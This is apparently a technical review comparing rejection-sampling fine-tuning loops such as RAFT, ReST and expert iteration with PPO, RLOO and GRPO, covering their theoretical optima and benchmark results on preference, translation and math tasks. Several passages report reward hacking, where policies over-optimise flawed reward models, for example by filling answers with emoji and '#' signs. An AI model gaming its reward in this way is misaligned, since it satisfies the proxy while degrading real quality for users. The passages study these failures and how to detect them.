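Two training methods with different update rules can still lead to the same final model. Each method's target is a reweighted copy of the reference model in the idealised case where every round draws unlimited samples for each prompt, the policy can fit any distribution over answers exactly, and the trainer samples at temperature 1 (from the policy's unmodified probabilities).

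### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective gives

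$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula as the solution to the penalised problem.

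If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before normalising. A correct answer that was four times as likely as another correct answer stays four times as likely. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 25% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor is then 7.39, which raises the odds of a correct answer from 1 to 3 to 2.46 to 1. The optimal policy is right 71.1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.468 nats. If the verifier gives +1 and −1 instead, $\beta$ has to double to give the same result.

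### The fixed point of a correctness filter

Fine-tuning on the correct answers maximises their average log-probability, which is highest when the policy matches the distribution of the training data. If $p$ is the reference model's success rate on the prompt, an exact fit gives

$$\pi(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

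After one round of fine-tuning on only correct answers, the policy is the reference model restricted to correct answers, with their relative odds unchanged. If the reference model answers correctly with probability $p = 0.25$, the new policy has an accuracy of 1 and a KL divergence from the reference of $\log(1/p) = 1.386$ nats. In the next round every sampled answer passes the filter, so the training data match the policy and further rounds don't change it.

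As $\beta$ shrinks, the penalised optimum approaches the same distribution. It does not reach it at any positive $\beta$, and the gap is largest on prompts that the reference model rarely solves.

| Starting success rate | Correctness filter: accuracy, KL | Penalty with β = 0.5: accuracy, KL | Penalty with β = 0.1: accuracy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 4.61 | 0.069, 0.08 | 0.996, 4.56 |
| 0.25 | 1, 1.39 | 0.711, 0.47 | 0.9999, 1.38 |
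| 0.90 | 1, 0.11 | 0.985, 0.06 | 0.999995, 0.11 |

Both methods move the model further on the 1% prompt than on the 25% prompt when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the 1% prompt stays mostly unsolved under the penalty, because the penalty for moving far enough to solve it would exceed the reward.

Without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), PPO and GRPO have many optimal policies, because every distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers earns the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same answer. The path that training takes determines which policy the model ends up with.

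ReST's reward threshold works like a verifier that accepts any answer scoring above it. If the model fits the filtered distribution exactly, it produces only those answers, and further rounds change nothing until the threshold rises.

### Repeated best-of-K has no such fixed point

RAFT's 2023 version keeps only the highest-scoring of $K$ sampled answers. If the reward is continuous, no two answers tie, and each score has a quantile $u$, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. A single sample from the reference model falls below quantile $u$ with probability $u$. The best of $K$ samples falls below it only if all $K$ do, which has probability $u^K$.

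After an exact fit, one sample from the new policy falls below $u$ with probability $u^K$, so the best of $K$ new samples does so with probability $(u^K)^K = u^{K^2}$. After $t$ rounds the probability is $u^{K^t}$, the same as for the best of $K^t$ samples from the original reference model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state this rule informally in *BOND*, where they train a policy to match best-of-$N$ directly. They use the rule to reach a large $N$ by repeating rounds with a small $N$.

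Writing $n = K^t$, the policy multiplies the reference model's probability at quantile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL is the average logarithm of that factor, and since the average of $\log u$ under the new policy is $-1/n$,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $K = 8$, the first three rounds give the following values.

| Round | Equivalent to the best of | Average quantile of an answer | KL in nats |
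|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.889 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.998 | 5.24 |

Each later round adds about $\log 8$ (2.08) nats, while the average answer has less and less room to rise in rank. Nothing in the loop stops this growth until the policy has concentrated on the top-scoring answer.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The KL can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any $n$, because the policy can at most give the better answer every time. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples, which is usually true of answers of a paragraph or more but not of one-word answers. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at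 most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.005 nats for $n = 512$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$.

The formula doesn't predict the KL of an actual RAFT run. Fifteen exact rounds with $K = 8$ would put the policy about 30 nats from the reference model on every prompt. But fifteen RAFT batches cover at most 37% of the prompt pool, so most of the movement on any given prompt has to come from generalisation, which the exact-fit assumption leaves out.

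### Rounds as a falling penalty

Best-of-$n$ also turns out to be the exact solution of a penalised problem. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ equals $n\, e^{(n-1)\log u}$, which has the form of the penalised optimum with $\log u$ as the reward and

$$\beta = \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Sessa and colleagues point out this correspondence. With $K = 8$, the loop's implied $\beta$ is 0.14 after one round and 0.002 after three. Each exact round of best-of-K moves the model to the optimum for a weaker penalty, whereas PPO with a fixed $\beta$ has the same optimum however long it trains.

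The two targets also respond differently to the size of a score. Best-of-K uses only the ranking, and one round can multiply an answer's probability by at most $K$. In the penalised optimum, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. If that point is the reward model's mistake, the penalised optimum amplifies the error far more than a single round of best-of-8 does. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes training more robust to this kind of error. Repeated rounds weaken the protection because the maximum factor grows to $K^t$ after $t$ rounds.

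Adding a KL penalty, for example the optional one in RAFT, can give the loop a fixed end point. At the penalised optimum, every answer to a given prompt has the same penalised reward, $\beta \log Z$, so the choice among them is random and the policy stays as it is. The loop may still have trouble settling there. Ranking depends only on the order of the rewards, however small the differences, so a round that starts near the optimum can overshoot it.

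*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the number of possible answers is finite, repeated best-of-n without mixing in other distributions converges to a policy that no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons. With a single reward model, that policy gives only the top-scoring answers. The paper's alternative mixes three distributions in each round by multiplying fractional powers of them and rescaling. With $n = 8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, one valid choice raises the best-of-8 distribution to the power 0.13, the current policy to 0.78 and the reference model to 0.09. This loop converges to an equilibrium that includes a KL penalty. None of the main RAFT, ReST or ReST-EM experiments mixed in the reference model this way.

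### The expectation–maximisation reading

Singh and colleagues derived ReST-EM by treating success as an event that the model should make likely. Given an answer $y$, the event has a probability proportional to $f(r(y))$, where $f$ is any non-decreasing function with no negative values. The aim is to maximise the logarithm of the total probability of success,

$$\log \sum_y \pi(y)\, f(r(y)).$$

Expectation–maximisation does this in two alternating steps. The expectation step reweights the current policy's answers to get a target $q(y) \propto \pi(y) f(r(y))$, and the maximisation step refits the policy to $q$. In a rejection-sampling loop, sampling and filtering are the expectation step, and supervised fine-tuning is the maximisation step. The procedure maximises a lower bound on the logarithm above, and neither step can decrease that bound. In practice, finite samples and an imperfect fit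 weaken this guarantee.

The choice of $f$ gives the different versions of the loop. A right-or-wrong $f$ gives the correctness filter, and an $f$ that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold gives ReST. With $f(r) = e^r$, the method is reward-weighted regression, an older technique from robotics. Each exact round then multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^r$, so $t$ rounds give

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

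After $t$ exact rounds of reward-weighted regression, the policy is the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds would therefore produce the same policy as one fully converged run of PPO with $\beta = 0.1$. In this version of the loop, the number of rounds controls the strength of regularisation, and stopping earlier is equivalent to using a larger KL penalty.

If the model fits the samples exactly, fine-tuning from the base model and fine-tuning from the current policy give the same result, because the target depends only on the samples. Sampling temperature changes that target. At a temperature of 0.7, two possible next tokens with odds of 4 to 1 appear in the samples at about 7 to 1. If the trainer fits those samples and samples again at 0.7, the odds in the new samples are about 17 to 1. The policy would therefore become less varied each round even if the filter accepted every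 sample.

### One gradient step is a policy-gradient step

Training never fits the data exactly, so the direction of each step also matters. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

When the reward is 1 or 0, this gradient is the one Zelikman and colleagues pointed out, and it equals the fine-tuning gradient multiplied by the success rate.

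PPO and GRPO also use wrong answers, because they subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. But a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer has no effect on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Xiong and colleagues use rewards of +1 and −1, which equal $2(r - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $r$ is 1 or 0. These rewards also leave the direction of the expected gradient unchanged, but double its size.

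A baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value. For a policy with one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer, the expected gradient from one sample at a success rate of 0.25 is 0.1875 with or without a baseline. Setting the baseline to the success rate lowers the variance from 0.105 to 0.047. At a success rate of 0.9, the same choice raises the variance from 0.001 to 0.058, because each rare wrong answer causes a large update. Training on correct answers alone, which uses no baseline, can therefore be less noisy than training with one.

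This equivalence holds only for answers that the current policy wrote. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites supervised fine-tuning on outside answers as a policy gradient that weights each answer by the inverse of its probability, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. With outside answers, subtracting a baseline also changes the expected gradient. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts the model's success rate from the weight of fixed, correct answers to shift training toward problems that the model usually fails.

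Fine-tuning on correct answers thus has the same expected first step on a prompt as a policy gradient method. Differences between the trained models must come from taking several steps on each batch, finite samples, the weight given to each prompt, clipping, and the KL term.

### Several steps on the same samples

Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per answer and gives correct answer A a probability of 0.20, correct answer B 0.05, and a wrong answer 0.75. The policy gradient is 0.15 for A's score, 0.0375 for B's and −0.1875 for the wrong answer's. A's score rises more than B's because A is already more common, so a step of size 1 raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 4 to about 4.5. Following the exact gradient, with fresh samples at every step, would eventually drive B's probability to zero.

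Fine-tuning to convergence on one large batch gives a different result. The first step has the same direction, but the ratio of A to B in the training data stays at 4 to 1. When the policy's odds rise above that, further fine-tuning pulls them back, and the policy ends at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Filtering therefore preserves the odds among correct answers when the loop fits each batch closely. A loop that takes one or two small steps per batch behaves more like a policy gradient without a KL penalty.

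Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, proved a similar result for a toy model in which a solution is a chain of reasoning steps, and some correct chains include a step that the base model rarely takes. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the plain policy gradient, PPO and GRPO all make those rare chains vanishingly unlikely. Adding the penalty helps preserve them. The theorem also covers RAFT, but the formula it uses for RAFT differentiates through the sampling distribution, which actual RAFT treats as fixed. The paper warns against applying the results directly to large models.

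Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain in another way why a batch of samples becomes less useful as training goes on. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of an answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. Because $\rho \geq 1 + \log \rho$, the expected reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\rho\, r] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[r\,(1 + \log \rho)\big].$$

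The left side is the expected reward under the current policy, and the right side is the fine-tuning objective plus a constant. Fine-tuning on filtered answers therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward. With a starting success rate of 0.25, both sides equal 0.25 at first. Once the policy has fitted the filtered data exactly, $\rho$ is 4 for every correct answer. The lower bound is then only 0.60, though the true success rate is 1.

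Each new round of the loop draws new samples, which makes the bound exact again. For a fixed dataset, Qin and Springenberg instead reweight the examples as the policy changes. Weights that follow the policy more closely give a tighter bound but a noisier gradient.

The reweighting can also lower performance without a KL term. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su et al., 2025) studies a method that weights each example by its current probability. The paper proves that this method gives a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning, but the method also concentrates training on examples to which the model already assigns high probability. After training on 10,000 medical questions, a LLaMA-2-7B model's average on three medical benchmarks fell from 31.4 to 29.2. Adding a KL term, in the opposite direction from PPO's, raised the average to 42.0. The examples came from a fixed dataset, so the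 experiment doesn't directly test a loop that keeps sampling from its own policy.

### Finite samples and the weight of each prompt

With four samples per prompt and a success rate of 0.25, there is a 32% chance that none is correct, in which case neither the filter nor GRPO learns from the prompt. At a success rate of 0.9, there is a 66% chance that all four are correct, and then only the filter trains on them. If the policy always solves a prompt, the filter's expected update is zero, but each batch still makes the answers it contains more likely.

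The number of correct answers the trainer keeps for each prompt also affects how much that prompt counts in training. This weighting matters because a real network shares its parameters across prompts and can't fit them all exactly. If the trainer keeps every correct answer, training favours easy prompts, which supply more of the data.

The imbalance isn't visible in the first gradient step, because the policy has little left to learn on the easy prompt. The table below uses the same one-number policy and gives the expected change in its log-odds per unit of step size. The column for one correct answer per prompt assumes that at least one sample is correct, and the GRPO column assumes a large group.

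| Success rate | Share of samples kept | First step, all correct answers | First step, one correct answer per prompt | First step, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Keeping all the correct answers gives the hard and easy prompts the same first step, as GRPO does. Over many steps on the same batch, however, the easy prompt has more influence on the compromise between the two because it supplies more of the data. Keeping one correct answer per prompt removes this advantage and favours the hard prompt from the start.

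The derivation of ReST-EM gives prompts equal weight because it maximises the logarithm of each prompt's success rate $p$. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, and dividing by $p$ cancels the extra weight of easy prompts. But Singh and colleagues' training objective weights each sample by its reward without dividing by $p$, so prompts with more correct answers count for more. Their cap of 10 solutions from 32 samples per problem restores part of the balance. Every problem with a success rate well above one in three reaches the cap and gets about the same weight, but harder problems still get less.

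## Which does better on harmlessness and other human-preference rewards?

A rejection-sampling loop beat PPO on a human-preference reward in three experiments from 2023 and 2024, while PPO did better in a fourth. Weak PPO runs may explain at least two of PPO's three losses. None of the main results isolates harmlessness, because they all average over prompts where safety is at most one of several concerns.

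Two of the experiments used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which has about 112,000 training examples. Each example consists of a prompt, an answer that people preferred and one they rejected. Some prompts are requests for everyday advice, and others are requests for help with something harmful.

### RAFT and PPO against the same reward model

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs. RAFT and PPO then started from the same SFT model and optimised the same reward. The team scored each policy's answers to 4,608 test prompts and measured its perplexity on the preferred test answers. A perplexity of 4 means the policy typically gives the next token of these answers a probability of about one in four, so lower is better. The RAFT runs below sampled at temperature 1 and had no KL penalty.

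| Answers from | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, rejected | 0.156 | |
| Dataset, preferred | 1.873 | |
| SFT model | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | about 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

RAFT with 32 samples had the highest reward of these policies, and both RAFT runs had lower perplexity than either PPO run. All four trained policies scored higher than the dataset's preferred answers. That doesn't prove their answers are better, since they were trained against the same reward model that scored them. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of fluency here, because fluent text in a different style from the dataset gets a worse perplexity.

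The reward gap of 0.217 between RAFT with K = 32 and PPO with β = 0.1 is small. The reward model predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring of two answers that far apart 55% of the time. The difference was much larger in a blind comparison by seven people. Across 100 prompts, they preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties.

However, RAFT beat PPO with β = 0.05 by only 44 wins to 32, with 24 ties. If the judges had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The human judges therefore clearly preferred RAFT to only one of the two PPO settings.

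RAFT with K = 32 also beat RAFT with K = 8, by 40 to 24. Nobody compared RAFT with K = 8 directly with PPO at β = 0.05, but their rewards are nearly equal and they did about equally well against RAFT with K = 32, so human judges might well have rated them even. GPT-4, which judged the same match-ups, would probably have favoured RAFT with K = 8. It preferred RAFT with K = 32 to PPO at β = 0.05 by 69 to 28, but to RAFT with K = 8 by only 48 to 37. Length may have affected its judgments. RAFT's answers with K = 32 were about 25% longer than PPO's at β = 0.05, and GPT-4's instructions listed depth and level of detail among the things to consider. The instructions also told it to ignore length, but it may not have done so.

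### How far the settings favoured RAFT

Dong and colleagues trained PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because it otherwise ran out of memory on their eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, whereas RAFT updated every weight. Using LoRA may have held PPO back, although Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, found that it made PPO more stable on mathematics without hurting performance. But they used matrices of rank 128, which can represent much richer changes than the rank-16 matrices in the RAFT paper.

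The memory limit also meant that RAFT used a less accurate reward model than it could have. RAFT loads one model at a time, so it could have used a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but PPO could not. That model predicted the preferred answer in nearly 82% of validation pairs, compared with about 76% for the 3-billion-parameter model used instead.

The team also tuned the two methods unevenly. For PPO, they tried three values of β, two learning rates and either one or four passes over each batch. They left its sampling settings at the software library's defaults because the KL estimate seemed to fail with more complicated settings. For RAFT, they varied the sampling temperature and the number of answers per prompt. PPO drew one answer per prompt, while the winning RAFT run drew 32.

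Dong and colleagues report that RAFT offered a better balance of reward and perplexity than PPO only once the reward passed 1.85, about 70% of the way from the SFT model's reward to that of the best RAFT policy in the table. They observed that fine-tuning changes the model a good deal at the start, and they acknowledge that RAFT may not beat PPO when only a slight change is wanted.

### Why a mean reward is not a measure of harmlessness

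The reward model gives every answer a single score, whether the prompt tests helpfulness or harmlessness. A better average can therefore hide worse behaviour on the harmful prompts. Suppose 60% of the test prompts were ordinary requests and 40% invited harm, and that RAFT scored 0.5 higher than PPO on the ordinary ones but 0.2 lower on the others. RAFT's overall lead would be 0.22, almost exactly what the experiment found, and yet PPO would be the safer model. (These proportions are invented.)

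An average is also a poor measure of rare failures. If one answer in a hundred were bad enough to score 7 points lower than usual, the mean would fall by only 0.07. Those answers could matter more than all the others once the model is deployed.

The RAFT paper reports no separate safety score, and its instructions to GPT-4 never mention harm. Its only direct evidence on harmful requests is a few printed examples. In one, a user who can't afford things in a shop asks how to take them without paying. The RAFT model strongly discourages stealing and suggests a loan or earning some money. The PPO model suggests asking a friend for help or looking for a discount, but doesn't object to stealing. Neither explains how to steal. In another example, a user insults their boyfriend's female friends. The RAFT model encourages the user to be more open-minded, while the PPO model asks for specific examples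 to support the opinion. RAFT looks slightly better in both cases, but two examples can't establish a difference between the methods.

A real test would score the harmful prompts separately and count how often each model gives a harmful answer. It would also count refusals of ordinary requests, because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything. Developers can also separate helpfulness from safety during training. Dong and colleagues note that Llama 2 and GPT-4 used different reward models for the two.

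### Simpler policy gradients did better than both

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same data with LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B, another open model. They also trained Pythia on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers to 1,000 test prompts against the preferred answers in the helpful-and-harmless data or, for TL;DR, against reference summaries. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

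The tests included two policy-gradient methods simpler than PPO. The "vanilla" policy gradient keeps PPO's critic but sets λ to 1 and removes the probability ratio and the clip. REINFORCE treats the whole answer as one action and replaces the critic with a running average of past rewards. Length and reward variance in the table are for the LLaMA policies.

| Method | TL;DR | Helpful-harmless, Pythia | Helpful-harmless, LLaMA | Average length in tokens | Reward variance |
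|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 | 3.7 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 | 3.1 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 3.2 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 | 3.0 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 | 3.1 |

PPO had the lowest win rate of these methods on every task, but this reflects how this PPO was built and configured more than the KL-penalised objective. Its LLaMA answers averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter of the length of RAFT's with four samples. In the RAFT paper, which used the same base model and dataset, PPO's answers were only about a fifth shorter than RAFT's. The KL penalty alone can't explain the short answers, because RLOO maximises the same penalised reward and its answers averaged about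 60 tokens. Switching from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient also raised the LLaMA win rate by 20 points.

RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons with equal numbers of samples. With 1,000 prompts, most of the gaps could be sampling error, but two are clearly larger, 4.7 points on TL;DR and 9.9 points on the helpful-and-harmless data with Pythia. A likely reason is that RLOO uses every answer it samples, while RAFT discards all but one.

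However, RAFT had few samples to choose from. Going from two samples to four raised its average win rate across the three tasks from 56.1 to 59.5, while RLOO's rose only from 61.3 to 61.9, so the gap more than halved. The original RAFT experiments used 8 to 32 samples, and RLOO might have no advantage in that range.

Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that low reward variance is desirable for harmlessness, since a single low-reward answer may be dangerous. But low variance can also mean that a policy is consistently mediocre. PPO had the lowest variance in the table and the worst win rates. The variances of RLOO and RAFT differed by only 0.1. The proportion of answers to harmful prompts that score below some danger level would be more informative than variance.

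Another test on Pythia varied the KL penalty, with two samples per prompt. At β = 0.1, RAFT and RLOO ended equally far from the reference model, and RLOO had the higher reward. At β = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and also moved further from the reference model. This fits reward ranking's tendency to overshoot the penalised optimum. Near that optimum, RLOO's advantages shrink towards zero, while RAFT still trains on its top answer with full weight.

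### Noisy rewards

Reward models make mistakes, and the two teams reached opposite conclusions about how well RAFT tolerates them. Dong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward scores. PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT with K = 32 hardly changed. Ahmadian and colleagues tried standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5, and RAFT lost far more reward than RLOO did at 3 and 5.

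Both results make sense given the amount of noise and the rival method. Suppose the true scores of the answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Picking the answer with the highest noisy score then keeps a fraction

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

of the improvement that a noiseless pick would give. When the noise is as large as the real differences, best-of-K keeps 71% of its gain, and with 32 samples that is still a large gain. When the noise is three times as large it keeps 32%, and at five times only 20%.

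RLOO doesn't lose its signal this way. Zero-mean noise that is independent of the answer cancels out of the expected policy gradient, so it makes each update less precise but doesn't shrink the average update. PPO benefits from the same cancellation in principle, but its critic also has to learn from the noisy rewards, which Dong and colleagues give as the reason it struggles. RAFT may therefore be more robust than PPO to moderate noise and less robust than RLOO to heavy noise. Neither experiment tested systematic errors, such as a reward model that consistently overrates confident but harmful advice, and these don't average out for any of the methods.

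### ReST and PPO on translation

ReST's comparison with PPO used the German–English translation data. Gulcehre and colleagues trained PPO with a setup from earlier translation research.

| Method | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
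| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 | 32 million |

PPO did no better than fine-tuning on ReST's unfiltered samples. PPO's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues take the drop as a sign that PPO exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

That explanation is doubtful. A policy that exploits a reward model should score well on it, but PPO gained only 0.7 points over the supervised model. A flat reward and a falling BLEU score are just as consistent with a badly tuned run. The paper gives a single PPO result and no KL coefficient for it, so readers can't tell whether the run used a KL penalty or how strong it was.

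The experiment is also a limited guide to chat models because the translation network was very small and translation leaves much less freedom than open conversation. Human raters compared ReST's translations with the supervised model's but not with PPO's. ReST scored much higher than PPO on the reward ReST optimised, but the comparison used one weak PPO run.

### AlpacaFarm, where PPO won

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of learning from preferences and found that PPO worked best among those that train the model. All the methods started from a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. The researchers used another 10,000 instructions to collect preferences between pairs of answers, and left 20,000 more unlabelled for methods such as PPO.

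Most of the judgments came from language models, at about a fiftieth of the cost of human ones. The team built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts. To imitate human inconsistency, they also flipped 25% of the simulated preferences used for training at random. They then trained and ranked the methods again with real human judgments. The rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that the team had only evaluated and not trained. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

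Dubois and colleagues found that PPO, with a KL penalty toward the SFT model, raised the win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 model from 44% to 55%. They used 805 instructions, so the gain is well beyond sampling error. Expert iteration did worse than PPO. This result deserves weight because they weren't promoting a training algorithm of their own, whereas the best method in the RAFT, RLOO and ReST papers was always the one that the paper proposed or championed.

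However, AlpacaFarm describes only one round of expert iteration, in which the model is fine-tuned on the best of its many answers to new instructions. RAFT repeats that cycle ten times or more, and ReST gained another 5.3 points from its second Grow step. AlpacaFarm is therefore good evidence that PPO can beat a single round of rejection sampling, but weaker evidence about repeated rounds.

It also provides little evidence on harmlessness. The 129 test prompts from Anthropic's data come from the helpfulness part. Typical instructions ask about the causes of the Great Depression or toys for imaginative play.

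Ahmadian and colleagues used simulated win rates, as AlpacaFarm did, and PPO had a lower win rate than RAFT on all three tasks. One of their three comparisons also used the same model as AlpacaFarm, LLaMA-7B. The model and the style of judging are therefore unlikely to explain why PPO won in AlpacaFarm and lost here. The quality of the PPO implementation is a more plausible reason, though the training data also differed.

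### Does PPO resist over-optimisation better?

Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration usually matched or beat PPO on mathematics, but they say PPO does better in work on human preferences. They suggest that PPO resists over-optimisation better because the clip and the KL penalty keep it near the initial policy, while expert iteration lacks this protection. This protection would matter much more with a reward model that makes mistakes than with a reliable verifier.

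The argument is plausible, but the evidence Havrilla and colleagues cite for it is mixed. Their sources are ReST, AlpacaFarm and a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues. AlpacaFarm's results support the argument, but the table in ReST, where the method scores 77.8 and 83.1 against PPO's 71.6, contradicts it. Elsewhere in their paper, Havrilla and colleagues cite ReST and AlpacaFarm, together with RAFT, as evidence that fine-tuning on high-reward answers can match PPO.

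Havrilla and colleagues also describe Kirk and colleagues' finding that, on summarisation and instruction following, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) generalised better than SFT models to inputs unlike their training data. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the same work for the finding that RLHF makes output less varied. The generalisation result supports reinforcement learning over SFT on a fixed dataset. But a rejection-sampling loop keeps generating new data, and Havrilla and colleagues credit this for the reduced overfitting they saw in both PPO and expert iteration. The loop could therefore also generalise better than SFT on a fixed dataset, but only a direct comparison would settle it.

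Dong and colleagues tested over-optimisation more directly. They trained RAFT and PPO against two weaker reward models, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used the 3-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for true quality. With both methods, the stand-in score rose and then fell even though the weaker model's score kept rising or levelled off, so PPO's restraints did not prevent the decline. With the 124-million-parameter model, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on the stand-in score but then lost a lot of it. Both methods over-optimised much less with the better 1.3-billion-parameter model, and RAFT's peak was slightly higher than PPO's.

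A rejection-sampling loop also lets developers inspect the answers before the model trains on them, a safeguard that Havrilla and colleagues' argument omits. An early reward model in the RAFT project mistakenly gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began using them often. The team noticed because the variety of the filtered data dropped quickly, and they cleaned or deleted the affected answers. Developers could remove harmful answers in the same way if they can recognise them. For subtler errors that nobody spots, Dong and colleagues recommend stopping training early, since the stand-in score typically began to fall around the time the optimised reward began rising more slowly or stopped rising.

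## Which does better on mathematical reasoning?

When a verifier supplies the reward, rejection-sampling loops and PPO usually score within a few percentage points of each other on mathematics. The gap was much larger in two cases. Expert iteration beat PPO by 14 to 18 points with Llama-2 models on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, while PPO beat expert iteration by more than 15 points on GSM8K with a model of only 150 million parameters.

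### Expert iteration and PPO on Llama-2

Havrilla and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024 on 7B and 13B Llama-2 models. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions to every training problem, removed wrong and duplicate solutions, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. They repeated this until accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising. This took two rounds when an SFT model generated the first solutions and four or five when a pretrained model did. For PPO, they sampled four solutions per problem, made four passes over each batch and used a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

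The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved with a single greedy answer. The last row is the best PPO result with extra guidance from a learned model that predicts whether a solution will reach the correct answer.

| | GSM8K after SFT, 7B | GSM8K after SFT, 13B | GSM8K without SFT, 7B | GSM8K without SFT, 13B | SVAMP without SFT, 7B | SVAMP without SFT, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
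| Before training | 41 | 48 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 31 | 40 | 58 | 69 |
| PPO, verifier only | 44 | 51 | 32 | 41 | 44 | 51 |
| PPO, best with learned guidance | 46 | 51 | 29 | 39 | 44 | 52 |

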